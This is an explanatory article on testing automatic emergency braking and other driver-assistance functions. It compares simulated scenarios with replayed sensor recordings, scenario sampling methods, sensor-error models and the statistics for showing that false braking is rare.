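# Testing driver-assistance perception and decisions with simulated scenarios and recorded sensor data

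## Driver-assistance functions, simulated scenarios and recorded drives

Driver-assistance functions warn the driver, brake or steer the car while the human driver remains responsible for the driving. They are also called advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), and examples include emergency braking and lane keeping. In automated driving, the system is responsible while it is engaged. The two fields share sensors, software and test methods, and much of the research on testing comes from work on automated driving.

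Emergency braking is the most regulated of these functions. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, made it compulsory from September 2029 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). According to that rule, rear-end crashes made up 32.5 per cent of all US road crashes in 2019, and 2,363 of them were fatal. In November 2026 the agency proposed delaying the requirement to 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which model-year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The European Union has required emergency braking on newly registered cars since July 2024.

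Manufacturers test these functions on proving grounds, on public roads and in the laboratory, where they use two methods, simulation and replay. Simulation computes a traffic situation and presents it to the system under test, which may be a piece of software, a control unit or a whole vehicle. It can create any dangerous situation, but it only imitates what a sensor registers. Replay feeds the system real sensor data that a car recorded on the road. The recorded drive does not change in response to the system's decisions, and it seldom includes a crash.

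### From image to brake pressure

In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) describe a small experimental system that covers the whole process from sensing to braking. They fitted a golf cart with an automotive radar, a camera and an actuator that pulls the brake pedal by chain and sprocket. In one run, the cart approached a cardboard box at 30 km/h and braked when the box was 10.3 metres ahead.

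The radar detected a set of reflections. Software merged neighbouring reflections that moved at similar speeds into one object, tracked it over time, and accepted it only after three consecutive radar updates. The software then calculated where the object should appear in the camera image and looked for edges in a small patch around that spot. If at least 2.5 per cent of the pixels in the patch lay on an edge, it counted the object as a real obstacle. The perception stage reported only that something solid was present, how far away it was, and how fast it was closing.

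The decision starts from those numbers. Its central quantity is the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

At a full 30 km/h, the cart covers 10.3 metres in about 1.2 seconds. Its rule was to brake for any confirmed obstacle between 3 and 25 metres away with a time to collision below 3.5 seconds.

A car needs a more careful decision than that, because it passes solid objects all day without hitting them. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a simplified emergency-braking function from four modules. The first detects objects, the second predicts where the ego vehicle (the car that carries the system) and each object will be over the next five seconds, and the third checks whether any predicted paths touch. Once a predicted collision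 has persisted for more than 0.3 seconds, the fourth requests moderate braking if the time to collision is below 1.6 seconds and maximum braking if it is below 0.6 seconds.

An emergency-braking function outputs a braking demand, which the vehicle's brakes then carry out. The original text of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), under which many countries approve these systems, defines "emergency braking" as a demand that the system sends to the vehicle's ordinary brakes, and requires that demand to be at least 5 m/s². The actual deceleration depends on hydraulic pressure, tyres and road surface. The regulation covers this by limiting impact speed. On a dry road, a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h must not touch it, and one approaching at 60 km/h may hit it at no more than 35 km/h.

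The perception stage passes the decision stage an object list, a table updated many times a second that records what surrounds the car, where each object is and how it moves. Some newer systems instead use a single neural network to turn images into driving commands, with no readable list in between. Where the list exists, it matters for testing because a perception error can look like a decision error, and vice versa. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a study of automated driving, reports runs in which the car ahead dropped out of perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the highway runs ended in a collision. The fault could lie with the perception, which lost the car, or with the controller, which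 kept no record of it, and a test that measures only braking cannot show which.

### What enters the system, and where the truth comes from

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones, defines a scenario as a description of the road, the environmental conditions, the road users and their behaviour over time. A simulator such as CARLA, which runs on a video-game engine, executes the scenario in steps. At each step, it moves every road user, computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would register from its current position, and passes the result to the system under test. Depending on the simulator, the result is a rendered camera image, a cloud of synthetic laser or radar reflections, or just a list of positions and speeds.

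Replay uses data recorded on a measurement drive. Vector's *Data Replay*, a product page from a maker of automotive test equipment, describes a typical bench. The bench feeds the recorded camera video into the real control unit through the same kind of electrical interface as in the car. It also sends the recorded messages from the vehicle's data bus and preserves the original timing of both. If the recording lacks a bus message that the control unit needs, the bench generates one.

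Both methods need ground truth, the reference account of what was really on the road, against which testers score perception. A simulator provides exact ground truth because every object in the scene has coordinates before it is rendered. For a recorded drive, somebody has to produce it afterwards. In the study by Akula and his co-authors, the first author inspected 320 image patches by eye, marked each as obstacle or no obstacle, and discarded three as ambiguous. Betschinske and Peters used drone recordings of traffic, which give the position and speed of every road user 25 times a second. These recordings are about as good as recorded ground truth gets, but they still needed corrections. One of the data sets lacked headings, so Betschinske and Peters estimated them from the direction of travel. Pedestrians came without dimensions, so they represented each one as a square 0.6 metres wide.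 They also discarded objects that appeared to slide sideways at more than 12 degrees, as probable measurement errors.

### A car that brakes while its recording drives on

The most important difference between simulation and replay is whether the surroundings can respond to the system's actions. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision, distinguishes closed-loop from open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, simulated objects respond to the system's actions. In open-loop testing, a unit supplies input, for instance by playing back a real drive, and "there is no feedback" from the system to its surroundings. Replay is therefore inherently open-loop, but a simulation can run either way.

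Suppose a car records a drive at a steady 50 km/h towards a parked van whose tail juts into the lane. The driver does not brake and edges round the van at the last moment. The recording is then replayed to the function with the thresholds of 1.6 and 0.6 seconds. At 22 metres the function commands moderate braking, but the next image still shows the van as close as it was in the original drive, because the recorded car did not slow down. One second later the van is 8 metres away, the time to collision has fallen to 0.6 seconds, and the function commands maximum braking.

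In a closed-loop simulation of the same approach, the first demand takes effect. If moderate braking is 5 m/s² and acts at once, the time to collision never drops below about 1.1 seconds, the function never demands maximum braking, and the car stops about 3 metres short of the van. The second demand in the replay log is therefore an artefact, because the first would have prevented the situation that triggered it. For an emergency brake, an open-loop result is good evidence up to the first intervention but weak evidence after it. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), on automated driving, describes the same drawback for other road users, because nobody can derive their further movements from the recording once the tested system would have acted differently.

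Some closed-loop test set-ups for automated driving let the ego vehicle move freely, with newly computed camera images, while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) works this way and lists the other road users' failure to react as a limitation. If the ego vehicle brakes where the recorded car did not, the car behind continues along its recorded path and can hit it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) selects departures from the recording that would end in such collisions, to test whether simulated traffic can avoid them. *AETHER* (2026) found that evaluation with replayed traffic systematically attributes collisions caused by the method to the driving software under test. Tests of emergency braking are especially prone to this error because rear-end collisions are also the harm feared from braking without cause.

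Open loop is still better for comparing two software versions, because both receive identical input and any difference in their output must come from the software. In closed loop, the first difference in braking puts the two cars in different places, and from then on they no longer face the same test. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), which collected practitioners' views, found a similar division, with open loop used for single components, especially the accuracy of perception, and closed loop for how perception, decisions and traffic interact. Closed loop is also harder to build. Jabłoński (2023), in *Improvement of Advanced Driving Assistant Systems performance*, found only a few successful closed-loop environments for driver assistance in the earlier literature.

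### False and missed activations

A false activation is an intervention when none was needed, and a missed activation is the absence of an intervention when one was needed. Both definitions depend on what "needed" means, and Betschinske and Peters found no agreement on this in the literature. Some researchers go by what the driver expects, some go by a measured level of danger, and others call braking necessary only if a collision would have followed without it. In the case of the parked van, the braking was justified by the measure of danger, because the time to collision was under 1.6 seconds, but false by the outcome, because the driver got past. UN Regulation No. 152 is closer to the driver's view, since under it the system should avoid braking where the driver "would not recognise an impending collision".

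Any driver-assistance function reduces its evidence to a score and compares the score with a threshold. Real obstacles and harmless things overlap in their scores, so changing the threshold to reduce missed activations increases false ones, and vice versa. With the edge threshold at 2.5 per cent, the golf cart's camera check missed 1 of 159 real obstacles and wrongly confirmed 80 of 158 harmless patches. Raising the threshold to 8 per cent cut the wrong confirmations to 24 but increased the misses to 29. Akula and colleagues chose the lower setting, and the cart braked in all 33 staged threats. It also braked in all three staged runs without a threat. A brake that fired every time would have produced the same results on those 36 runs, so a count of missed activations means little without a count of false ones.

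*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes the opposite choice, for a last-resort brake in automated vehicles. With road users crossing the car's path, the brake was applied unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 trials (1.12 per cent) and missed 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (24.2 per cent). Its designers accept this miss rate because they expect the main driving system to deal with most crossings first. The same work shows how easily a test campaign can become unbalanced. When the car ahead braked, the emergency brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, but that campaign had just 18 trials in which braking was unnecessary, too few to assess false alarms.

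Waiting longer before reacting has the same effect as raising the threshold. Another radar update or another 0.3 seconds of consistent prediction filters out phantoms, but at 50 km/h the vehicle travels 4 metres in those 0.3 seconds. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, and at least one of them rises when the evidence gets worse. In the golf cart's evening recordings, street lighting and reflections added edges to the image. With the threshold unchanged, the share of confirmed patches that contained an obstacle fell from over three quarters by day to 27 per cent.

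In driver assistance, false activations are arguably a greater concern than their counts alone suggest. After a missed activation, a driver who has not come to rely on the function is no worse off than in a car without it. A false activation creates a new danger and may lead the driver to switch the function off. UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), from the UN body that hosts the vehicle regulations, reports that the French market authority had received hundreds of reports about emergency-braking systems, amid media coverage of false braking. In January 2026 Germany and Japan proposed an informal group to revise Regulation No. 152, and UNECE's *AEBS* (2026) lists the proposal as approved. NHTSA is now also asking for data on false braking. Such data are hard to obtain because showing that false activations are rare enough takes a very large number of recorded kilometres.

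### Control against realism

Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues (2023), in *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation*, ranked test environments for automated driving by how they produce their content. They gave replay a high mark for visual fidelity, a low one for diversity and none at all for controllability. Simulators built on a 3D engine scored high on controllability and anywhere from low to high on visual fidelity. The comparison carries over to driver assistance:

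| | Simulated scenario | Replay of a recorded drive |
|---|---|---|
| Rare danger | On demand, in as many variants as wanted | Only if it happened while a car was recording |
| Sensor realism | As good as the models of sensor, light and materials | Real, within the limits of the recording sensor |
| Exact ground truth | Yes, as a by-product | No; people, other sensors or later analysis supply it |
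| Repeatability | High, if the simulator is deterministic | High; the input is identical each time |
| Reaction to the system | Yes, in closed loop | None |
| Surprises nobody thought to model | Few | Those that occurred on the recorded roads |

Simulated scenarios and recorded drives differ less in repeatability than they seem to. Some simulators give different results on repeated runs of the same scenario, which Lambertenghi and colleagues list among the things that make simulated results hard to compare with real ones. A recording never varies, but a control unit processing it in real time may still respond slightly differently from one run to the next.

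The difference in the last row is the hardest to make up with extra work. An engineer can add fog, low sun or a fallen ladder to a simulator, but only after thinking of it. Betschinske and Peters regard road tests as indispensable because they reveal causes of false braking that nobody knew to look for. The golf cart's street lights are a small example. A recording contains only the surprises that occurred on the roads and days it covers, and a change to the camera can make older recordings less useful. How much a simulator's imperfections matter has to be measured, because an image can look wrong to a person without affecting the braking, or look right and still affect it. Researchers have compared simulated and real results directly.

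### Images, object lists and the in-the-loop family

Whether the data are simulated or recorded, a tester must choose where in the processing chain to inject them. Raw camera images enter at the start, so the system has to detect a pedestrian before it can brake for him. An object list enters in the middle and already includes the pedestrian, so it does not test perception.

Betschinske and Peters state that they did the second. Their function received the position, speed and acceleration of any road user whose centre lay within 200 metres and a 60-degree field of view. They did not model a camera or radar, so fog could not hide a road user and a street lamp could not be mistaken for an obstacle. This is a sensible choice for a study of when braking is justified, because it keeps perception errors from affecting the result, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the car brakes for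 pedestrians at night. The same limit applies to the fast traffic simulators that Mütsch and colleagues class as abstract, which compute movements but no sensor data and are therefore used to test prediction, planning and control. A tester can delete a car from an object list for half a second to see how such a perception error would affect braking, but this does not measure how often the camera makes one.

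Engineers also sort tests by how much of the real product takes part, and the names all end in "in-the-loop". The definitions in Regulation No. 171, in the EUR-Lex text, run roughly in the order of development:

- In model-in-the-loop testing the function is still an algorithm in a development tool, without dedicated hardware.
- Software-in-the-loop testing runs the executable code, often close to the final version, on ordinary computers.
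- Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the final control unit, running the final software, to a simulated environment on a bench.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real car on a test bed or track and surrounds it with partly or wholly virtual traffic.

Each step replaces a simulated part with the real one, which usually makes testing slower and reduces the number of tests that can be run. Software on ordinary computers can run in many copies at once and doesn't have to run in real time, but a physical control unit needs its input in real time.

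Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the labels do not settle which parts of a test are real. They propose stating this separately for the scenario, the road users, perception, localisation (working out the car's own position), the actuators and the control unit. For example, a hardware-in-the-loop bench may feed object lists to a production control unit, which tests real hardware but not perception. If the bench instead feeds the unit recorded video, as Vector does, perception receives real images, but the unit's brake demand cannot affect the recording, so the loop is open despite the name.

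## Volkswagen's emergency braking in simulated consumer tests

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates the safety of new cars, and since 2014 it has tested emergency braking more thoroughly. Its protocol sets a speed and a path for each test run but allows small deviations, because even a driving robot can't hold either one exactly. Engineers from Volkswagen, Chalmers University and RWTH Aachen used simulation to find out whether those deviations matter. In *Simulations on Consumer Tests*, Berger, Block and colleagues (2015) simulated 2,732 runs in which the car strayed slightly from the ideal line. In a companion paper with the same main title, Berger, Block and colleagues (2015) varied the speed within the permitted range. The simulator let them raise the speed by a few tenths of a kilometre per hour without changing anything else.

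### The test and its tolerances

The protocol of the time had three rear-end scenarios: a stationary car ahead, a car moving at 20 km/h, and a car that brakes from 50 km/h. The two papers use the stationary car. Testers start at 10 km/h and raise the speed in 10 km/h steps, up to 50 km/h. After a collision, they lower the speed by 5 km/h and continue in 5 km/h steps. The score depends on the test car's speed at impact.

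A run is valid if the ego vehicle stays within set tolerances from four seconds before the expected collision until the system acts. It may exceed the test speed by up to 1 km/h, stray up to 10 centimetres to either side and turn at up to 1 degree per second. The US consumer test has wider limits because a person drives the car.

### A supplier's function as a black box

The engineers treated the supplier's braking function as a black box, controlling its inputs and recording its outputs. A program called Virtual Test Drive simulated the road and both cars, and sent data about every object to a second program, which ran the braking function. A virtual driver followed a path the engineers had computed in advance, with a new position every 40 milliseconds.

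The simulation stopped when the function called for emergency braking. From there the engineers calculated the remaining speed, assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds and then a constant deceleration of 3.5 m/s². With speed v in metres per second and distance D in metres, this amounts to:

(speed at impact)² = v² − 2 × 3.5 × (D − 0.3v)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. The test was open-loop, which is acceptable for studying when the function first intervenes.

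The Euro NCAP part had 297 cases, covering nine nominal speeds, each with eleven values 0.1 km/h apart, on three paths. One path was straight, and the other two weaved within the permitted 10 centimetres, one starting to the left and the other to the right. The US part had 715 cases, and the rest were repeats and extra runs. Each run took about a minute, and the whole set about 45.5 hours.

The function usually braked later on a weaving path, as the engineers expected. At 32.6 km/h, this delay made the car hit the target on both weaving paths, whereas it stopped in time on the straight one, but that speed lies between two official test speeds. Other results were harder to explain. Around 30 and 35 km/h, the function triggered at the same moment on all three paths, although the weaving car was almost 10 centimetres off the straight path. The trigger moments differed most around 25 km/h, where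 the paths were only about 2 centimetres apart.

In the US cases, the delay caused by weaving was twice as long at about 72 km/h as at about 40 km/h, which made a difference of almost 8 km/h in speed. These runs strayed by up to 0.6 metres. The article equates that with the US tolerance of 1 foot, but 1 foot is about 0.3 metres, so the widest runs may not have been valid tests.

### Less than one kilometre per hour

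The companion paper concentrates on the 25 km/h test. These are the results at constant speed, with the distance to the target when the function triggered and the calculated speed at impact:

| Speed | Straight path | Weaving path |
|---|---|---|
| 25.0 km/h | 9.28 m, no impact | 8.72 m, 4.8 km/h |
| 25.4 km/h | 9.08 m, 5.4 km/h | 9.36 m, 1.8 km/h |
| 25.8 km/h | 9.14 m, 6.35 km/h | 9.43 m, 3.8 km/h |

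All six runs are within the tolerances, so the same car could avoid the target in one valid test and hit it in another. Weaving made the car brake later at 25.0 km/h but earlier at the two higher speeds. In a second set of runs, the car sped up gently just before the expected trigger point. In most cases it braked earlier than at constant speed, and every run on the straight path ended without contact.

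The trigger distances are better evidence than the impact speeds. The formula reproduces the 4.8 km/h in the table, but for the two faster straight runs it gives about 3.7 and 5.6 km/h, while the table lists 5.4 and 6.35. The engineers also limited the assumed deceleration to 3.5 m/s² for illustration, which is below the minimum of 5 m/s² in UN Regulation No. 152. At 5 m/s² with the same delay, the car would have stopped in every run in the table.

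The simulator's time step may explain part of the odd pattern. If the speed runs used the same 40-millisecond step as the larger study, a car at 25 km/h moved 28 centimetres per step, and the differences of 56, 28 and 29 centimetres between the straight and weaving runs in the table correspond to about two, one and one steps. The function's trigger point does seem to move within the tolerances, but whether that would lower a real car's score depends on its brakes and on timing differences smaller than one step. The simulation results show which speeds and paths to test on a proving ground, and Berger and his co-authors recommend checking the anomalies there and discussing them with the supplier.

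### From a sentence to an executable run

Engineers commonly describe scenarios at three levels. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) trace these levels to the PEGASUS project on automated driving. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the car approaches a stationary car from behind". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, such as a speed of 25 to 26 km/h and an offset of up to 10 centimetres to either side. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, such as 25.4 km/h and no offset, so that a simulator can run it.

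Volkswagen automated the last step. The engineers wrote a base scenario with the road, the two cars and their starting positions in a small, purpose-built language. The 25 km/h scenario inherited these and specified only the differences. A generator converted the result into the file format of Virtual Test Drive, and a separate file held the ego vehicle's path point by point. To switch simulators, the engineers would have to replace the generator but not the scenarios.

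The path was the hardest thing to reduce to parameters. Berger and his co-authors represent the possible paths as a tree that starts from the collision and branches backwards in time, with one branch for each move the car could have made at that moment. If the car can move left, move right or go straight at each of 20 moments, there are 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion, so they picked three of them.

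### Why a full grid fails

Even with simple paths, the number of runs is the product of the number of values for each parameter. Suppose a tester wants to cover emergency braking behind a car that may itself be slowing down:

| Parameter | Range and step | Values | Runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 10 to 50 km/h, by 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Speed of the car ahead | 0 to 40 km/h, by 2 | 21 | 861 |
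| Distance at the start | 12 to 50 m, by 2 | 20 | 17,220 |
| Deceleration of the car ahead | 1 to 10 m/s², by 1 | 10 | 172,200 |
| Sideways offset | −0.5 to 0.5 m, by 0.1 | 11 | 1,894,200 |

At Volkswagen's rate of one run a minute, a grid of four parameters takes about 120 days to test and a grid of five takes 3.6 years. The five-parameter grid would still miss everything in the previous table, because its speeds go straight from 25 to 26 km/h. With speed steps of 0.1 km/h, it would take 35 years. A hundred computers would cut that to about four months, but the whole set would have to be run again for the next software version, and it does not yet include weather, road friction or the driver's behaviour.

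Testers therefore run a selection, which they should choose based on whether they want to know how much a function helps on average or where it fails.

### Importance sampling and active sampling

To estimate an average, a tester could draw scenarios as often as they occur on the road. Most of the runs would then be harmless and would contribute almost nothing to an estimate of crashes. In importance sampling the tester deliberately runs too many dangerous scenarios and corrects for it afterwards. The standard estimator, as in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), is:

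estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if not. The probability of scenario xᵢ on the road is p(xᵢ), and the probability that the tester selected it is q(xᵢ).

Suppose drivers look away for more than two seconds in one of every 1,000 approaches, and a tester includes such a long glance in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs. Of those 500 runs, 200 end in a crash, and none of the 500 runs without a long glance do. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of long glances divided by their frequency in the simulation, 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 200 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 4 crashes in 10,000 approaches. If long glances were simulated at their real frequency, 1,000 runs would include about one long glance and most likely no crash.

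The method works badly when the tester guesses wrong about what is dangerous. If a single attentive driver had crashed in that example, that run would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate from 4 to 24 in 10,000. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains more generally that the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes unreliable when the chosen distribution matches the real one poorly.

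Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed if the sampling distribution is chosen well. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an example using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. 100 million ordinary random runs put the failure probability at 0.845 per cent. Importance sampling approached that value quickly, while the estimate from ordinary sampling still fluctuated considerably. Similar savings on real roads are harder to justify. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review covering assisted and automated driving, found no literature that calculates how much driving a tester saves by choosing difficult routes.

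In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive sampling to an emergency-braking system that the software company Zenseact uses for internal testing. They started from 44 rear-end crashes in Volvo's accident database and replaced the following driver's braking with a driver model, which had 67 possible durations for a glance off the road and 15 levels of maximum braking. Simulating every combination with and without the emergency brake took 44 × 67 × 15 × 2 = 88,440 runs. They ran them all to get correct results to compare the sampling estimates with. The system prevented 84.5 per cent of the simulated crashes and cut the mean impact speed from 26.3 to 3.0 km/h, counting a prevented crash as zero.

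They then tested how closely a sample could approach that answer. One importance-sampling scheme chose scenarios by how likely they were, and another also favoured long glances and high possible impact speeds. In active sampling, the computer revises its choice as results come in. After each batch it trains a model on the runs so far and selects the next scenarios with a probability proportional to:

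wᵢ × √( p̂ᵢ × [ (ŷᵢ − μ̂)² + σ² ] )

The weight wᵢ is the probability of scenario i in the driver model, and p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance that it ends in a crash without the system. The term ŷᵢ is the system's predicted benefit in that scenario, μ̂ is the current estimate of the average benefit, and σ is the typical error of the prediction. The formula therefore favours scenarios that are likely to occur and to end in a crash without the system, and where the system's benefit is likely to be far from average or hard to predict.

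When the methods were used on their own, active sampling was more accurate than both importance-sampling schemes, except in small samples. Simple logic about crashes also made some simulations unnecessary. If a driver who looks away for two seconds avoids the crash, a driver who looks away for one second and brakes at least as hard will avoid it too. At 6,000 runs, about 7 per cent of the full grid, this logic reduced the error of active sampling by 32 to 89 per cent, depending on the quantity being estimated. When Yang and her co-authors used this logic, or sampled each of the 44 crashes separately, importance sampling did about as well as active sampling, so the simpler method may be enough for a tester who understands the scenario.

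### Bayesian optimisation

Both sampling methods estimate averages, and Yang and her co-authors suggest Bayesian optimisation as better for finding extreme cases. This method needs a measure of how dangerous each run was, such as the shortest time to collision. After a few initial runs, a statistical model predicts this measure for every combination of parameters and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule picks the next run where the model predicts danger or is very uncertain. The result updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

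Awasthi and his co-authors tested the search on a motion planner for automated driving on a two-lane highway. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them. A full grid of 1,331 runs contained two groups of failures, in which the car left the road or the planner found no solution. The search typically found an example of each in fewer than 100 runs. With six parameters, the grid had 19,800 runs, but the best version of the search needed about as many runs as before.

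The search needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than the grid, but the grid is a weak baseline. The two groups had 52 and 56 members among the grid's 1,331 runs, so random picks from the grid would find one of each after about 36 runs on average. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the search is better than chance. The search also stopped once it had found both groups, which Awasthi and his co-authors already knew about from the grid. Someone testing a new function wouldn't know which groups exist, and so couldn't tell if one was missing.

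One selection rule, which strongly favours scenarios close to failures already found, missed one of the two groups of failures in 5 out of 10 searches with one measure of danger and in 2 out of 10 with another. Alternating between two measures of danger worked better in the larger problem. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) addresses the same weakness with a genetic algorithm that keeps several distinct kinds of dangerous scenario throughout the search. With any of these algorithms, the share of failures among the selected runs can't be used to estimate how often failures happen on the road, because the search is designed to find them.

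### Perfect, noisy and physical sensors

All these methods can run thousands of scenarios only if each run takes little computation, which depends largely on the sensor model. An idealised model gives the exact position and speed of every object in the sensor's field of view. A statistical (or phenomenological) model adds typical errors to this data, such as a distance that is off by 20 centimetres or a missing object. A physical model computes the raw signal, for example a radar echo or a camera image, and the real processing software then has to find the objects in it. This requires far more computation and a detailed description of shapes and materials. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 28 model the physics of sensors, most often laser scanners (LiDAR). The categories are still under discussion, and ISO (2025) has a draft standard for classifying such models.

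In *Assessing Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Maschke, Preu and colleagues at Volkswagen (2024) measured how much the choice affects a function's estimated benefit. They used openPASS, an open-source simulator for this kind of assessment, and data from GIDAS, a German project that investigates about 2,000 crashes a year in detail. For some of these crashes, the GIDAS database contains a reconstruction of the last five seconds before impact. They took the 1,589 rear-end crashes among 11,512 reconstructions, added an emergency brake to the car behind and simulated each crash again. The brake could decelerate the car at up to 3 m/s² from 1.5 seconds before the collision, and at up to 10 m/s² from 0.6 seconds.

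With an idealised radar, the brake prevented 32.3 per cent of the crashes. It intervened too late or too weakly in 67.2 per cent and did nothing in 0.5 per cent. Maschke and his co-authors then switched to a statistical radar model, which lost objects whose signal was too weak. The standard deviation of its distance errors was 0.1 metres at close range and 0.3 metres at long range, and that of its speed errors was 0.1 km/h. Because these errors were random, the team simulated every crash 1,000 times. The median share of prevented crashes fell to 26.7 per cent, and individual repetitions of the whole set differed by up to 7.8 percentage points.

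With the noisy sensor, about one in six of the crashes that the brake had prevented with perfect data happened. In most of them the brake still intervened, but later, because the radar had confirmed the object late or the calculated time to collision was wrong. The size of this drop in prevented crashes depends on the chosen errors and on this particular brake. Maschke and his co-authors expect a smaller drop from a function that accounts for uncertainty in its measurements. Every scenario in the data set is a crash, so the results cannot show whether a noisy sensor also causes unnecessary braking.

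These figures can't be compared with the 84.5 per cent in the Volvo study, because the brakes, the crashes and the method of generating the crashes all differ. Such estimates are most useful for comparing two versions of a function under the same conditions.

Newer work examines whether simulated errors have the right form as well as the right size. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) reconstructed vehicles' paths from LiDAR detections. Perfect detection and random deletion of objects both gave results that differed significantly from those with real detections, but a model that had learned from data when a LiDAR misses a vehicle did not. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found that a camera's errors in position and speed are correlated because it calculates speed from successive positions. Time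 to collision depends on both, so a simulation that draws the two errors independently will get the spread of times to collision wrong.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added perception errors to simulated automated driving and compared how often accidents followed each type. Errors in recognising objects raised the odds of an accident about fourfold, more than timing errors did. Missed objects and blind regions were the worst. A statistical model that only blurs distances may therefore leave out the most dangerous errors.

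*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested automated-driving software with two simulators in several scenarios, including emergency braking for a crossing pedestrian. The simpler simulator supplied exact object data and simplified vehicle movement, while the more detailed one simulated LiDAR and more realistic physics. A classifier was trained on paired runs to predict where the two simulators usually agree on whether the software fails. Scenarios where it predicted agreement ran in the simpler simulator, and all others ran in the detailed one. In the same time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. In the braking scenario, the simpler simulator was only 1.8 times as fast as the detailed one.

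### What an object list leaves out

The Volkswagen simulation supplied the braking function with object data, so it did not test perception. On a proving ground, the stationary car is a dummy that the camera and radar must first recognise as a vehicle. A function could do well in all 2,732 simulated runs and still fail the real test because its camera misses the dummy or recognises it half a second late.

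Simulating with exact data can also make small effects look more important than they are in a car. At constant speed, the trigger distances in the 25 km/h test differed by about 0.7 metres at most, and the radar errors in the openPASS study have a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 metres. Noise in a real sensor might hide some of the difference between 25.0 and 25.4 km/h. Repeated tests at the same speed would then give different results, which a single simulated run with exact data could not predict.

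Adding errors to the object list covers only the errors that somebody has measured or thought of. It also doesn't test the perception software as it runs in the car. One practitioner interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, pointed out that neural networks may behave differently after engineers convert and compress them for the vehicle's computer. To test that computer together with its camera software, engineers have to give it images, which they can render in a simulator and feed to a real camera unit on a bench.

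## Recorded traffic replayed to find unnecessary emergency braking

To simulate a missed activation, a tester stages a known danger and checks whether the function brakes. To simulate a false activation, the tester would have to know in advance which harmless thing the function will mistake for a danger. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) summarises studies of lorries in normal service that found false alerts caused by bridges and road signs. Engineers can model such a bridge once they know about it, but the simulation doesn't show how often drivers pass one. Recorded traffic contains harmless things about as often as drivers meet them, provided that the test routes resemble normal driving, so engineers can use it to estimate how many kilometres a car covers between false activations.

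### Three divided by the distance

Suppose a function brakes without cause r times per kilometre on average, and each of these events is independent of the others. The number of events in N kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rN). A drive without a false activation doesn't prove that r is zero, but it makes high values of r implausible. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which such a drive would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

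e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ N ≈ 3/N

Testers need about 300,000 km of driving without a false activation to show that a function brakes unnecessarily less than once per 100,000 km. At an average of 50 km/h, that takes 6,000 hours.

The same calculation appears in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by a function's limitations rather than a defect. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* works through the standard's emergency braking example, which uses a confidence level of 67 per cent. At that level, 110,000 km would be enough for the same target, compared with 460,000 km at 99 per cent.

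The target in the standard's example comes from crash statistics. The function may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is a strict limit because most false braking doesn't end in a collision. If only one false activation in ten led to a collision, the function could brake falsely ten times as often for the same harm, and the test would need only a tenth of the distance. The tester would then need evidence for that one-in-ten rate.

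Even a good function can easily fail such a test. A function with a true rate of one false activation per 300,000 km, three times better than required, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 300,000 km without one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be almost thirty times better than required. Testers can allow for one false activation if they decide to do so beforehand, but the required distance then rises to about 474,000 km. They can't keep driving after a failure until the result improves, because this gives a bad function extra chances to pass by luck. Under the review's rule, testers must modify the function and start again after a failed test.

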